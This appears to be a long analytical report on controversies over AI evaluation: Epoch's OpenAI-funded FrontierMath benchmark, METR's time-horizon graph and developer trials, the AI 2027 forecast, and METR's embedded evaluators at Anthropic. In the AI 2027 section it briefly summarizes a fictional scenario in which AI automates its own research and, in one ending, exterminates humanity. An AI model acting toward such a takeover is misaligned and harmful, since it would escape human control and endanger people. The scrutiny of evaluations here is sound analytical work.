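*'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of AI companies' claims, who wanted to know what Epoch and OpenAI had agreed, what advantage OpenAI had gained, and whether it had trained on the problems. He also thought the o3 presentation exaggerated OpenAI's progress. Critics often combined three separate charges: that Epoch and OpenAI kept the funding secret, that OpenAI had access to the test while its rivals did not, and that the o3 score was false. Epoch admitted the secrecy, and the contract gave OpenAI the unequal access. Nobody has shown that the score was false.

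### What OpenAI bought

Epoch explained the terms soon after the complaint, in a post titled *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the statements and solutions to all of them except a planned holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch was still finalizing. OpenAI would receive the statements of those 50 but not the solutions, so that Epoch could check results independently.

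Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. Google and Anthropic therefore could not study the test as OpenAI could.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to say publicly who was paying. It asked before the November launch and received permission in time for the o3 announcement. For about six weeks, people read about FrontierMath without knowing that an AI company had commissioned it. They could first learn this on the day OpenAI announced o3's record result.

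The contract terms that Epoch published don't mention training. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Such a promise is hard to enforce. It also doesn't obviously cover repeated testing, in which a company tries many versions of a model and keeps whichever changes raise the score, without ever training on a problem. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all, but outsiders had no way to check.

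### The secrecy

Besiroglu apologized, saying that Epoch "should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent" from the start. He also said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding earlier. But Epoch acknowledged a few days later that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told only some of them.

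This matters because some of the mathematicians might have refused to write problems for an AI company, or asked for more money. Others may have thought they were helping to warn of dangerous progress, and would have objected to giving one developer a hard benchmark to work toward.

Epoch's first attempt to reassure people was also inaccurate. Besiroglu described a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen and that let Epoch verify results. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set, and Epoch's later post made clear that OpenAI would see the problem statements.

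Epoch then promised that contributors would be able to learn about industry funding and data access before taking part, and that it would publicly disclose both for its benchmarks without waiting to be asked. It also said it would contact existing contributors individually.

### The o3 score

Glazer thought the 25% score OpenAI reported for o3 was accurate, but said that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself. He saw no incentive for OpenAI to lie about an internal result. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, found this sad. He argued that scientists caught lying used to lose their careers, but a technology company racing to dominate a market only needs people to believe a lie until competitors can no longer catch up. Romer predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch test o3 independently.

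He was wrong about that. On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own result of about 10% for the released version of o3 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). But the higher figure had stood for four months by then, and OpenAI already had a newer model that scored between 15% and 19% on Epoch's test. Romer's argument only requires a false claim to last about that long.

Epoch and OpenAI tested different versions of o3, so the fall from 25% to 10% does not prove that OpenAI's claim was false. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said that the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different set of reasoning tests, also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's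 o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. If o3 had merely memorized FrontierMath, its scores on other tests would not have dropped as well.

The testing conditions differed too. In the notes to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch says it was not involved in OpenAI's runs and suggests three possible causes of the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and manage a long task) or given the model more computing time. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

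The change in problems probably can't account for the whole gap. Scoring 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If all 180 remained in the larger set and the December model had failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored about 16%. The rest of the gap would then have to come from the model, the computing time or the scaffold. OpenAI's December chart also had a darker bar at about 7%, which some readers took to be the score from a single attempt at each problem.

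OpenAI most likely reported a real result, but for a model and an amount of computing that its customers never got. It is fair to complain that the announcement encouraged people to expect the same performance from the product, but that is a different complaint from fraud.

Epoch has since shown how much effort alone can change a score. In September 2026 it gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, budgeting $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%, for roughly $20,000. With larger budgets, varied setups and repeated attempts, it solved five, or 7%, for more than $220,000. The December 2024 announcement needed a warning like the one in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts only the 3% as a benchmark score and repeats this beneath the table of additional solutions.

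Companies' own figures still need checking. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had scored 87.8% on one test. OpenAI changed this to 78% about three hours later and to 83% the next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). It had also given journalists a draft that listed Astra's score on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, as 98.6%, but the published version listed 99.99%. The company said that it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. That is plausible, and the ARC Prize Foundation's own test gave 99.9% under particular conditions. But a reader who saw only the first version of the announcement would have had the wrong figure for Anthropic's model.

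### Whether the access helped

Romer compared OpenAI to a rich student who gets every possible exam question in advance and arranges help with the answers. He called the holdout set an illusion, because a company that has the statement of a problem can pay a mathematician to solve it.

Epoch's current terms only partly address this objection. The main set, which Epoch sorts by difficulty into Tiers 1 to 3, had 290 private problems before Epoch revised the benchmark in June 2026. OpenAI had all the statements and 237 of the solutions, so Romer's objection applies to the other 53. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of harder, research-level problems that OpenAI also paid for. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. Epoch withheld both for the other 20, so OpenAI could not hire anyone to solve them.

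If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it holds, its models should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch has published this comparison for several models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solution | Solved, where Epoch holds it out |
|---|---|---|
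| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did better on the problems the company had never seen. Epoch described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model had learned the particular test instead of the mathematics. This is reasonable, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a small benefit from access. A cleaner test would compare a Google or Anthropic model's scores on the same two groups, since neither company has seen either group.

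On Tiers 1 to 3, the gap is ten points in the direction critics would expect, but Epoch reports that it is not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant, so this comparison could easily miss a modest advantage. However, it can rule out cheating in which a model simply recites the answers.

The holdout also depends on OpenAI's good faith because Epoch has to send the problems to whatever computers run the model being tested. Epoch tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through a separate hosting company, for data security. It tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so all 48 private Tier 4 problems passed through OpenAI's service. There is no evidence that OpenAI collected them, but Epoch could not have prevented it from doing so.

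Epoch changed the ownership for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. The benchmark consists of problems that no mathematician has solved, so no company can hold the answers. For each problem, Epoch wrote a program that checks proposed solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch owns the benchmark outright and sells access to the checking programs to anyone. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer. Its rivals can now buy the same advantage, which they could not do with the original benchmark, but Epoch again had a commercial tie to one company it tests.

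### The departures to Mechanize

In April 2025, three months after apologizing for the secrecy, Besiroglu announced that he was leaving Epoch to start Mechanize with Ege Erdil, also at Epoch, and Matthew Barnett, who had already left. The company would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI developers could use to teach models to do people's jobs, with the aim of automating the whole economy. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company's website described the market as "absurdly large" and measured it by the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year.

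Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic on X took the announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding into the development of more capable models. One complaint was that donors worried about AI had paid for Epoch's work, and three of the people who did it were now using their expertise to speed AI up. The other was about credibility. Someone who plans to sell automation gains if investors believe it will come soon and on a large scale, so readers had a reason to re-examine what the three had predicted while working for a nonprofit.

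In his reported defense, Besiroglu spoke more about automation than about Epoch. He told TechCrunch that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in work AI could not do, and that people also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. Barnett said they were betting on their view that the main value of AI would come from broad automation. Defenders said the founders had publicly argued against the usual case for AI risk, so nobody who had followed them should feel deceived.

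Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, replied in an online discussion that his staff held a range of views and that this helped Epoch work out what would happen. He had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He pointed out that *AI 2027*, a scenario he disagreed with, had relied heavily on Epoch's work.

Sevilla's last point is a good answer for Epoch's data, since figures used by people with opposite convictions probably don't favor either side much. It is a weaker answer for forecasts, which depend more on the forecaster's judgment. Outsiders can't tell whether the founders' belief in automation led them to start the company or the prospect of a company strengthened the belief. Dyos reports the suspicion about Epoch's research but no evidence that Epoch's confidential work went to Mechanize. Still, Besiroglu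 and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about another month after the announcement, and the January promises would not have helped a reader judge their work in that time, because those promises covered sponsorship and access to data, not the staff's business plans.

### Who relies on Epoch now

Epoch now puts a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on FrontierMath's results page, with a link to a conflict of interest statement. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its model Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch also disclosed the payment beside the result, said it had signed no confidentiality agreement, and reported a score of 2% on Tier 4. Technical errors affected eight of the 48 problems, so the score may understate the model's ability. But xAI is very unlikely to have wanted such a low score, and publishing a result that a paying client doesn't want is better evidence of editorial independence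 than a policy.

Our World in Data, a widely used source of charts on global problems, includes Epoch's scores in *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). It repeats the notice there and adds that OpenAI's own models are among those tested. This is probably the clearest case of disclosure restoring trust, because a publisher with no stake in the dispute knew about the conflict, told its readers and used the figures anyway. The Decoder, which had reported critically on the funding in 2025, later relied on Epoch's testing to report a record by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

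Mathematicians still work with Epoch. Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik form the editorial board of Open Problems, and Bloom chose the 68 Erdős problems. Mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems have reviewed models' solutions. But nobody has counted the mathematicians who stopped contributing after January 2025, so this shows only that Epoch can still recruit good ones.

Some of these people may use Epoch's figures because few other groups produce anything similar, rather than because they trust them. FrontierMath's users have also had a reason for doubt unrelated to OpenAI. In May 2026 Epoch said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed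 errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Since the o3 scores of 10% and 25% both came from earlier versions, neither precisely measures what the model could do.

Epoch deserves credit for publishing such an embarrassing result, but outsiders could not have found most of these errors because they could not see the problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* makes a related objection, that the public cannot tell what a higher score means without seeing which problems a model solved. Keeping the problems secret protects the test from cheating but also hides its mistakes. Epoch's Erdős benchmark avoids this by publishing its problems and code so that anyone can rerun the test, though solutions will eventually leak into training data.

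A funding notice, a holdout set and open code can reassure someone who wants to know whether a score is right, but they are not aimed at the people who were angry about Mechanize. Elmore objected to speeding up AI at all, and more accurate measurements would not answer that objection.

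## Disputed trend lines and forecasts: METR's time horizons and AI 2027

The dispute over METR's time horizons is larger than the FrontierMath dispute, which was about one model's score, because people use time horizons to describe how fast AI in general is improving. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared its graph to Moore's law, the long trend toward denser computer chips. Forecasters also rely on the graph, including the AI Futures Project in *AI 2027*.

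### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 software and research tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of a list of four files, takes a person three seconds, and one of the longest, speeding up a program for testing stock trades, takes eight hours. METR timed contractors on most of the longer tasks and its staff on those that take seconds. It generally used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as a task's length. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

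Models fail more often as tasks get longer. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and h and β are fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Success falls faster with task length when β is larger. In August 2025, for example, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to figures posted by the LessWrong user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The same curve implies that GPT-5 would succeed about 20% of the time on tasks that take a person twelve and a half hours.

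Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). If the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029.

In January 2026 METR expanded its test set to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Two months later METR described an error in its curve fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, leaving the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By May the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models, and METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

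On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

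### Who timed the tasks, and how METR paid them

Nathan Witkin makes the harshest criticism in *Against the METR graph*, which Transformer published. He mainly objects to METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans. For the largest group of tasks, METR recruited 140 engineers, mostly through its employees' professional networks. The original graph used 286 of their successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that three acquaintances of METR's staff can't show how long a job takes humans in general.

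METR also paid these engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so those who worked more slowly earned more. It offered bonuses for finishing and for being the fastest, but Witkin thinks the speed bonus was too uncertain to matter.

Hourly pay is less damaging than it sounds, because a contractor who can start another paid task after finishing the first earns the same wage either way, and working slowly puts the bonus at risk. The problem Kwa and colleagues saw was that stuck contractors tended to guess or give up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Because METR counted only successful attempts, hard tasks may look shorter than they are, which would make AI look worse than it is. Any slow work encouraged by hourly pay would have the opposite effect.

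Witkin's best evidence comes from METR. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the engineers who maintained it. METR acknowledges on its results page that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knows the project would be faster. The graph is therefore a poor guide to how much of an experienced employee's work AI can do.

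Errors in METR's estimates of task length matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves, as long as the estimates are off by the same factor at every length. Suppose METR overstates every task's length by a factor of ten. Correcting this would lower every horizon tenfold, or about 3.3 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, AI would reach any given horizon about 1.9 years later than the graph shows, but it would be improving just as fast.

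Witkin replies that the error probably grows with task length. An expert can't do a ten-second task much faster than a contractor, but might need only two hours for a task that takes a contractor ten. Suppose METR times one-minute tasks correctly, but its 1,000-minute tasks really take 250 minutes. Progress that METR counts as about ten doublings would then be about eight, and the doubling time would be about 259 days instead of 207. This is his strongest argument, because it affects the slope of the trend, which METR's defenders consider the robust part. However, on 5-to-15-minute tasks, METR's contractors spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR therefore overstates the length of some short tasks too, which partly offsets the effect.

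### Long tasks, coin flips and software

METR has very few long tasks with measured human times. After the January 2026 revision, 31 tasks were at least eight hours long, but people had successfully completed only five of them under timed conditions. METR estimated the length of the rest, and its own analysis found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this would inflate the best models' horizons. When METR made a rough correction for this, those horizons fell by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

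One of the paper's main authors discussed this openly in a January 2026 note for METR. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A colleague, Tom Cunningham, had also pointed out that systematic errors in the untimed tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

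Critics also object to the 50% success threshold, since few employers would give a job to someone who fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter, though they grew at about the same rate. Epoch AI argues that demanding still higher reliability could shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. METR agrees that a model with a two-hour horizon can't simply take over two-hour jobs. It says that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than it has in total.

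The graph also gives little direct evidence about work outside software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and using a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons rose exponentially in these areas too, but from very different levels. For visual computer tasks, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Witkin, replying to readers on Transformer's site, objected that these benchmarks share the same defects, that they often use guesses of how long the tasks take people, and that AI companies train their models to do well on them.

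### What an outsider can check

METR publishes its code and the result of every attempt, but not most of the tasks. Several people outside METR have used this data to test the criticisms.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes the experience of writing a task for METR. Nobody completed the task under METR's timed conditions, so its length was an estimate that relied partly on hours reported by a tester the contributor had hired. Both earned more if the number of hours was higher. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

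But removing all the estimated tasks barely changed the result. The contributor then kept only the fully private tasks, which AI companies were least likely to have trained on, and this pushed the projected date for month-long AI tasks to 2039. METR's researchers replied that this filter had also removed the easiest tasks, which made the trend very noisy. Restoring those tasks and counting a month as 167 working hours brought the date back to mid-2030. The contributor corrected the post, and both versions are still visible.

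Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, fitted better curves to the data from all 228 tasks. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They did not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons.

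In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) gives the most thorough check of the human times, varying them in many ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

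| Criticism | What the check found | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| METR estimated many task lengths | The contributor found almost the same trend without those tasks | Yes |
| METR left out failed human attempts | ErnestScribbler found horizons 28% to 47% higher, with little change in doubling time | Yes |
| The curve has the wrong shape | METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% | Yes |
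| Models may have trained on public tasks | METR found changes of 5% to 10% for most models without them, but a 40% drop for Opus 4.6 | Partly |
| Better contractors may have taken the harder tasks | Unknown | No, METR has not released the data |
| The tasks are tidier than real work | METR found worse results on messier tasks, but a similar trend | Partly |

The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and both METR and outsiders have to take its word for this.

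The doubling time has survived every reanalysis by people who don't depend on METR, so Witkin went too far in telling readers that the graph should not change anyone's opinion at all. His criticism of the horizons themselves holds up better. But the reanalyses use METR's tasks, so they can't show whether AI is improving as fast at work that can't be scored automatically.

### Why METR draws the graph

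Other critics question METR's motives. Some think the graph feeds investors' enthusiasm, and others think it spreads the AI safety movement's alarm. Investors and people worried about AI have both used the graph. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was this one. Nguyen and Fithian note that the graph also helped inspire calls to slow AI down, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

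A steep line helps a company raise money and helps a donor worried about AI justify a grant, so hype and alarm would both bias METR's graph in the same direction. Among people with an interest in the graph, only those who want to head off regulation would clearly prefer a flat line. A reader who suspects METR of either hype or alarm can therefore look for signs that it chose the steeper or scarier option when it had a choice.

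The evidence of bias in METR's work is mixed. The January 2026 revision made recent progress look faster, but the March correction lowered the newest models' horizons. Kwa and colleagues also used the same method to calculate a time horizon for the human contractors, and got only about 1.5 hours. A group that wanted to frighten people could have used that figure to announce that AI would overtake human professionals within months, but METR put it in an appendix and explained why it was artificially low. However, Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result because METR considers messier tasks more realistic.

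METR's time horizons paper also has ties to Anthropic and *AI 2027*. One of its authors later worked at Anthropic. The acknowledgments thank Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for substantial feedback. The paper disclosed their help, and reviewers don't control a paper's results. But agreement between METR's trend and the AI Futures Project's forecasts is not independent confirmation, because the forecasters used METR's data and Lifland commented on the paper.

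### From caveats to headlines

The original paper had several pages on its limitations, but most people saw only the chart. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus acknowledged that the paper did not claim to cover tasks in general, and he blamed social media posts for the claim that it did. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR and co-wrote the paper, told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark the journalist Derek Thompson quoted.

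Grady and Huang left out a caveat when they extended the seven-month doubling to predict agents that would "work reliably" on day-long tasks by 2028 and century-long ones by 2037. That doubling time is for tasks completed with 50% success, and METR says its data can't support estimates at very high reliability. METR also calls any prediction about horizons of months or years fraught. For instance, it has not defined what a three-year task would mean, because its tasks involve no collaboration, while most long human projects do. Newsroom America reported that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, but the headline figure was seven months, and four was METR's estimate of a possible recent speedup.

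METR bears some of the responsibility. In its own summary, it said the trend predicted agents that could do a large share of software tasks that now take people days or weeks. Witkin considers this misleading, because METR measures whether AI sometimes completes tidy tasks of a kind that took a few contractors that long. METR first titled the paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and later added the word "Software", which addresses one of the most common misreadings.

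Employees can also undo an organization's caution. The day after METR released its November 2026 estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR staff member Ajeya Cotra (2026) published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, with a subtitle about superintelligence within a year. Cotra rightly disclosed that the views were her own and that she had not worked on the report or seen the unredacted version. But more people will see the headline than the disclosures, and many will take it as METR's conclusion.

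### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR has also published a result that neither investors nor donors alarmed about AI would have wanted. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in July 2025, reports a randomized trial in which 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

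The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI, though the size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The large gap between the programmers' beliefs and the result undermined a common kind of evidence for AI's usefulness, people's own reports that it helps them.

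Summaries such as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* mention the exponential trend and the slowdown in the trial of programmers without explaining how both can be true. The most likely explanation is that the programmers knew their projects thoroughly, while the graph compares AI with people who lack that familiarity. This makes the graph a weaker guide to real jobs. METR had already found that AI did worse on METR's own code than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would.

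METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. This time, programmers who returned from the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks they thought AI would help with most.

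Readers who suspect METR of exaggerating progress should give the first trial extra weight because its result went against METR's presumed interest. The second trial deserves less weight because its result moved in the direction METR's critics would expect, and because METR's claim of a larger gain depends on people and tasks missing from the data. Still, METR's explanation is plausible, and METR described the new data as weak evidence when it could have announced a speedup. The trials don't show whether the graph is right, but they do show that METR will publish a widely quoted result that makes AI look less useful.

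### AI 2027 and its author's equity

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research. In the story, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027. The story then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI exterminates humanity. Separate documents explain the forecasts behind the story.

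Readers had an unusual reason to think Kokotajlo was sincere. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement that would have barred him from criticizing it. He refused, although he risked losing equity he had already earned, which he estimated made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the restriction.

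His refusal is strong evidence of sincerity, because few people would risk that much money for a view they didn't hold. He ultimately kept the equity, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. The refusal isn't evidence that his forecasts are accurate, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. His earlier record is more useful for judging accuracy. Anyone can compare *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario he published in 2021, with what happened, and many readers later found it impressively close.

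### The forecast's arithmetic

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, examined the forecast's code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the forecast's methods extended METR's graph until AI could do very long programming tasks. In some versions, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times never add up to more than 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, AI would reach one working month in about 28 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 900 times shorter, it would take about 39 months, only 11 months longer. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the lower starting point would add 44 months.

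Titotal argued that this version of the forecast therefore depended very little on METR's data, and that the team had not justified the shape of the curve. Titotal also found that a chart the team had circulated didn't show the curve the code used. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but he and his co-authors still defended the general approach.

The acceleration assumption is reasonable in principle. METR's researchers grant that an AI able to do any human job would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually speed up. But there is little data on when or by how much. The METR author who wrote the January 2026 note found that changing this one setting in the project's later model could move the arrival of fully automated coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050. A reader who saw only the date would not know how heavily it depended on a judgment call.

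### How the forecast has done so far

In December 2025, the AI 2027 team released a new model that put fully automated coding about three years later than their original forecast had. They moved their estimates earlier again during 2026 as AI improved faster.

At first, progress fell behind the AI 2027 scenario. In August 2025, commenters replying to tdo noted that the best model scored about 75% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, when the scenario called for 85% by the end of that month. The forecast's accelerating curve also put the 80% time horizon at four hours at the end of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about one hour. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought large jumps were possible that year but found that progress was only perhaps 50% faster than usual. In its own review,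 the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

METR's November 2026 report estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called this several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The comparison is inexact, because the scenario's speedup covers only better algorithms, while METR's covers capability progress from every cause. METR's estimate also ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, critics who treated the slow start of 2025 as a refutation now have a weaker case. The scenario's central prediction is that AI will surpass the best programmers in March 2027.

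### What the story format cost

AI 2027 would have had far fewer readers if its forecasts had been published without the story. The scenario also gives dates and numbers, so people on a forum could judge it wrong within five months, which they could not have done with a vague warning.

A detailed story can make a forecast seem more certain than it is. Each added event makes the scenario less probable, even if easier to imagine. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. AI 2027 presented its scenario as one plausible path, but many readers took it as a prediction of human extinction on a fixed timeline.

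The title *AI 2027* helped make an ordinary revision in response to evidence look like a failed prediction. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year for the milestone, but he thought it slightly more likely than not that it would come later, and some of his co-authors expected it later still. After the team published later dates, the *Guardian* reported in January 2026 that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity".

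Anyone who already suspected the AI safety movement of raising false alarms could take that headline as confirmation, while readers of the technical documents would have seen a group changing its mind and explaining why. AI 2027 could have avoided part of this by leaving the year out of its title, though it would have drawn less attention. It could also have put the range of dates on the first page, next to the story, where journalists would have seen it.

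## Evaluators inside the companies: METR at Anthropic in 2026

METR publishes the result of every attempt behind its time horizons, so critics could rerun the calculations. Its work inside Anthropic is much harder to check. During 2026 METR's staff read confidential reports, interviewed employees, and published their conclusions after Anthropic had removed most of the strongest evidence. Readers have to rely heavily on METR's word, so its ties to Anthropic matter more here than for the time horizons.

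### Amodei's proposal and the October terms

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example. The team would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. Amodei compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees. He wrote that Anthropic would give evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

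Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, described their access as comparable to an employee's and reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

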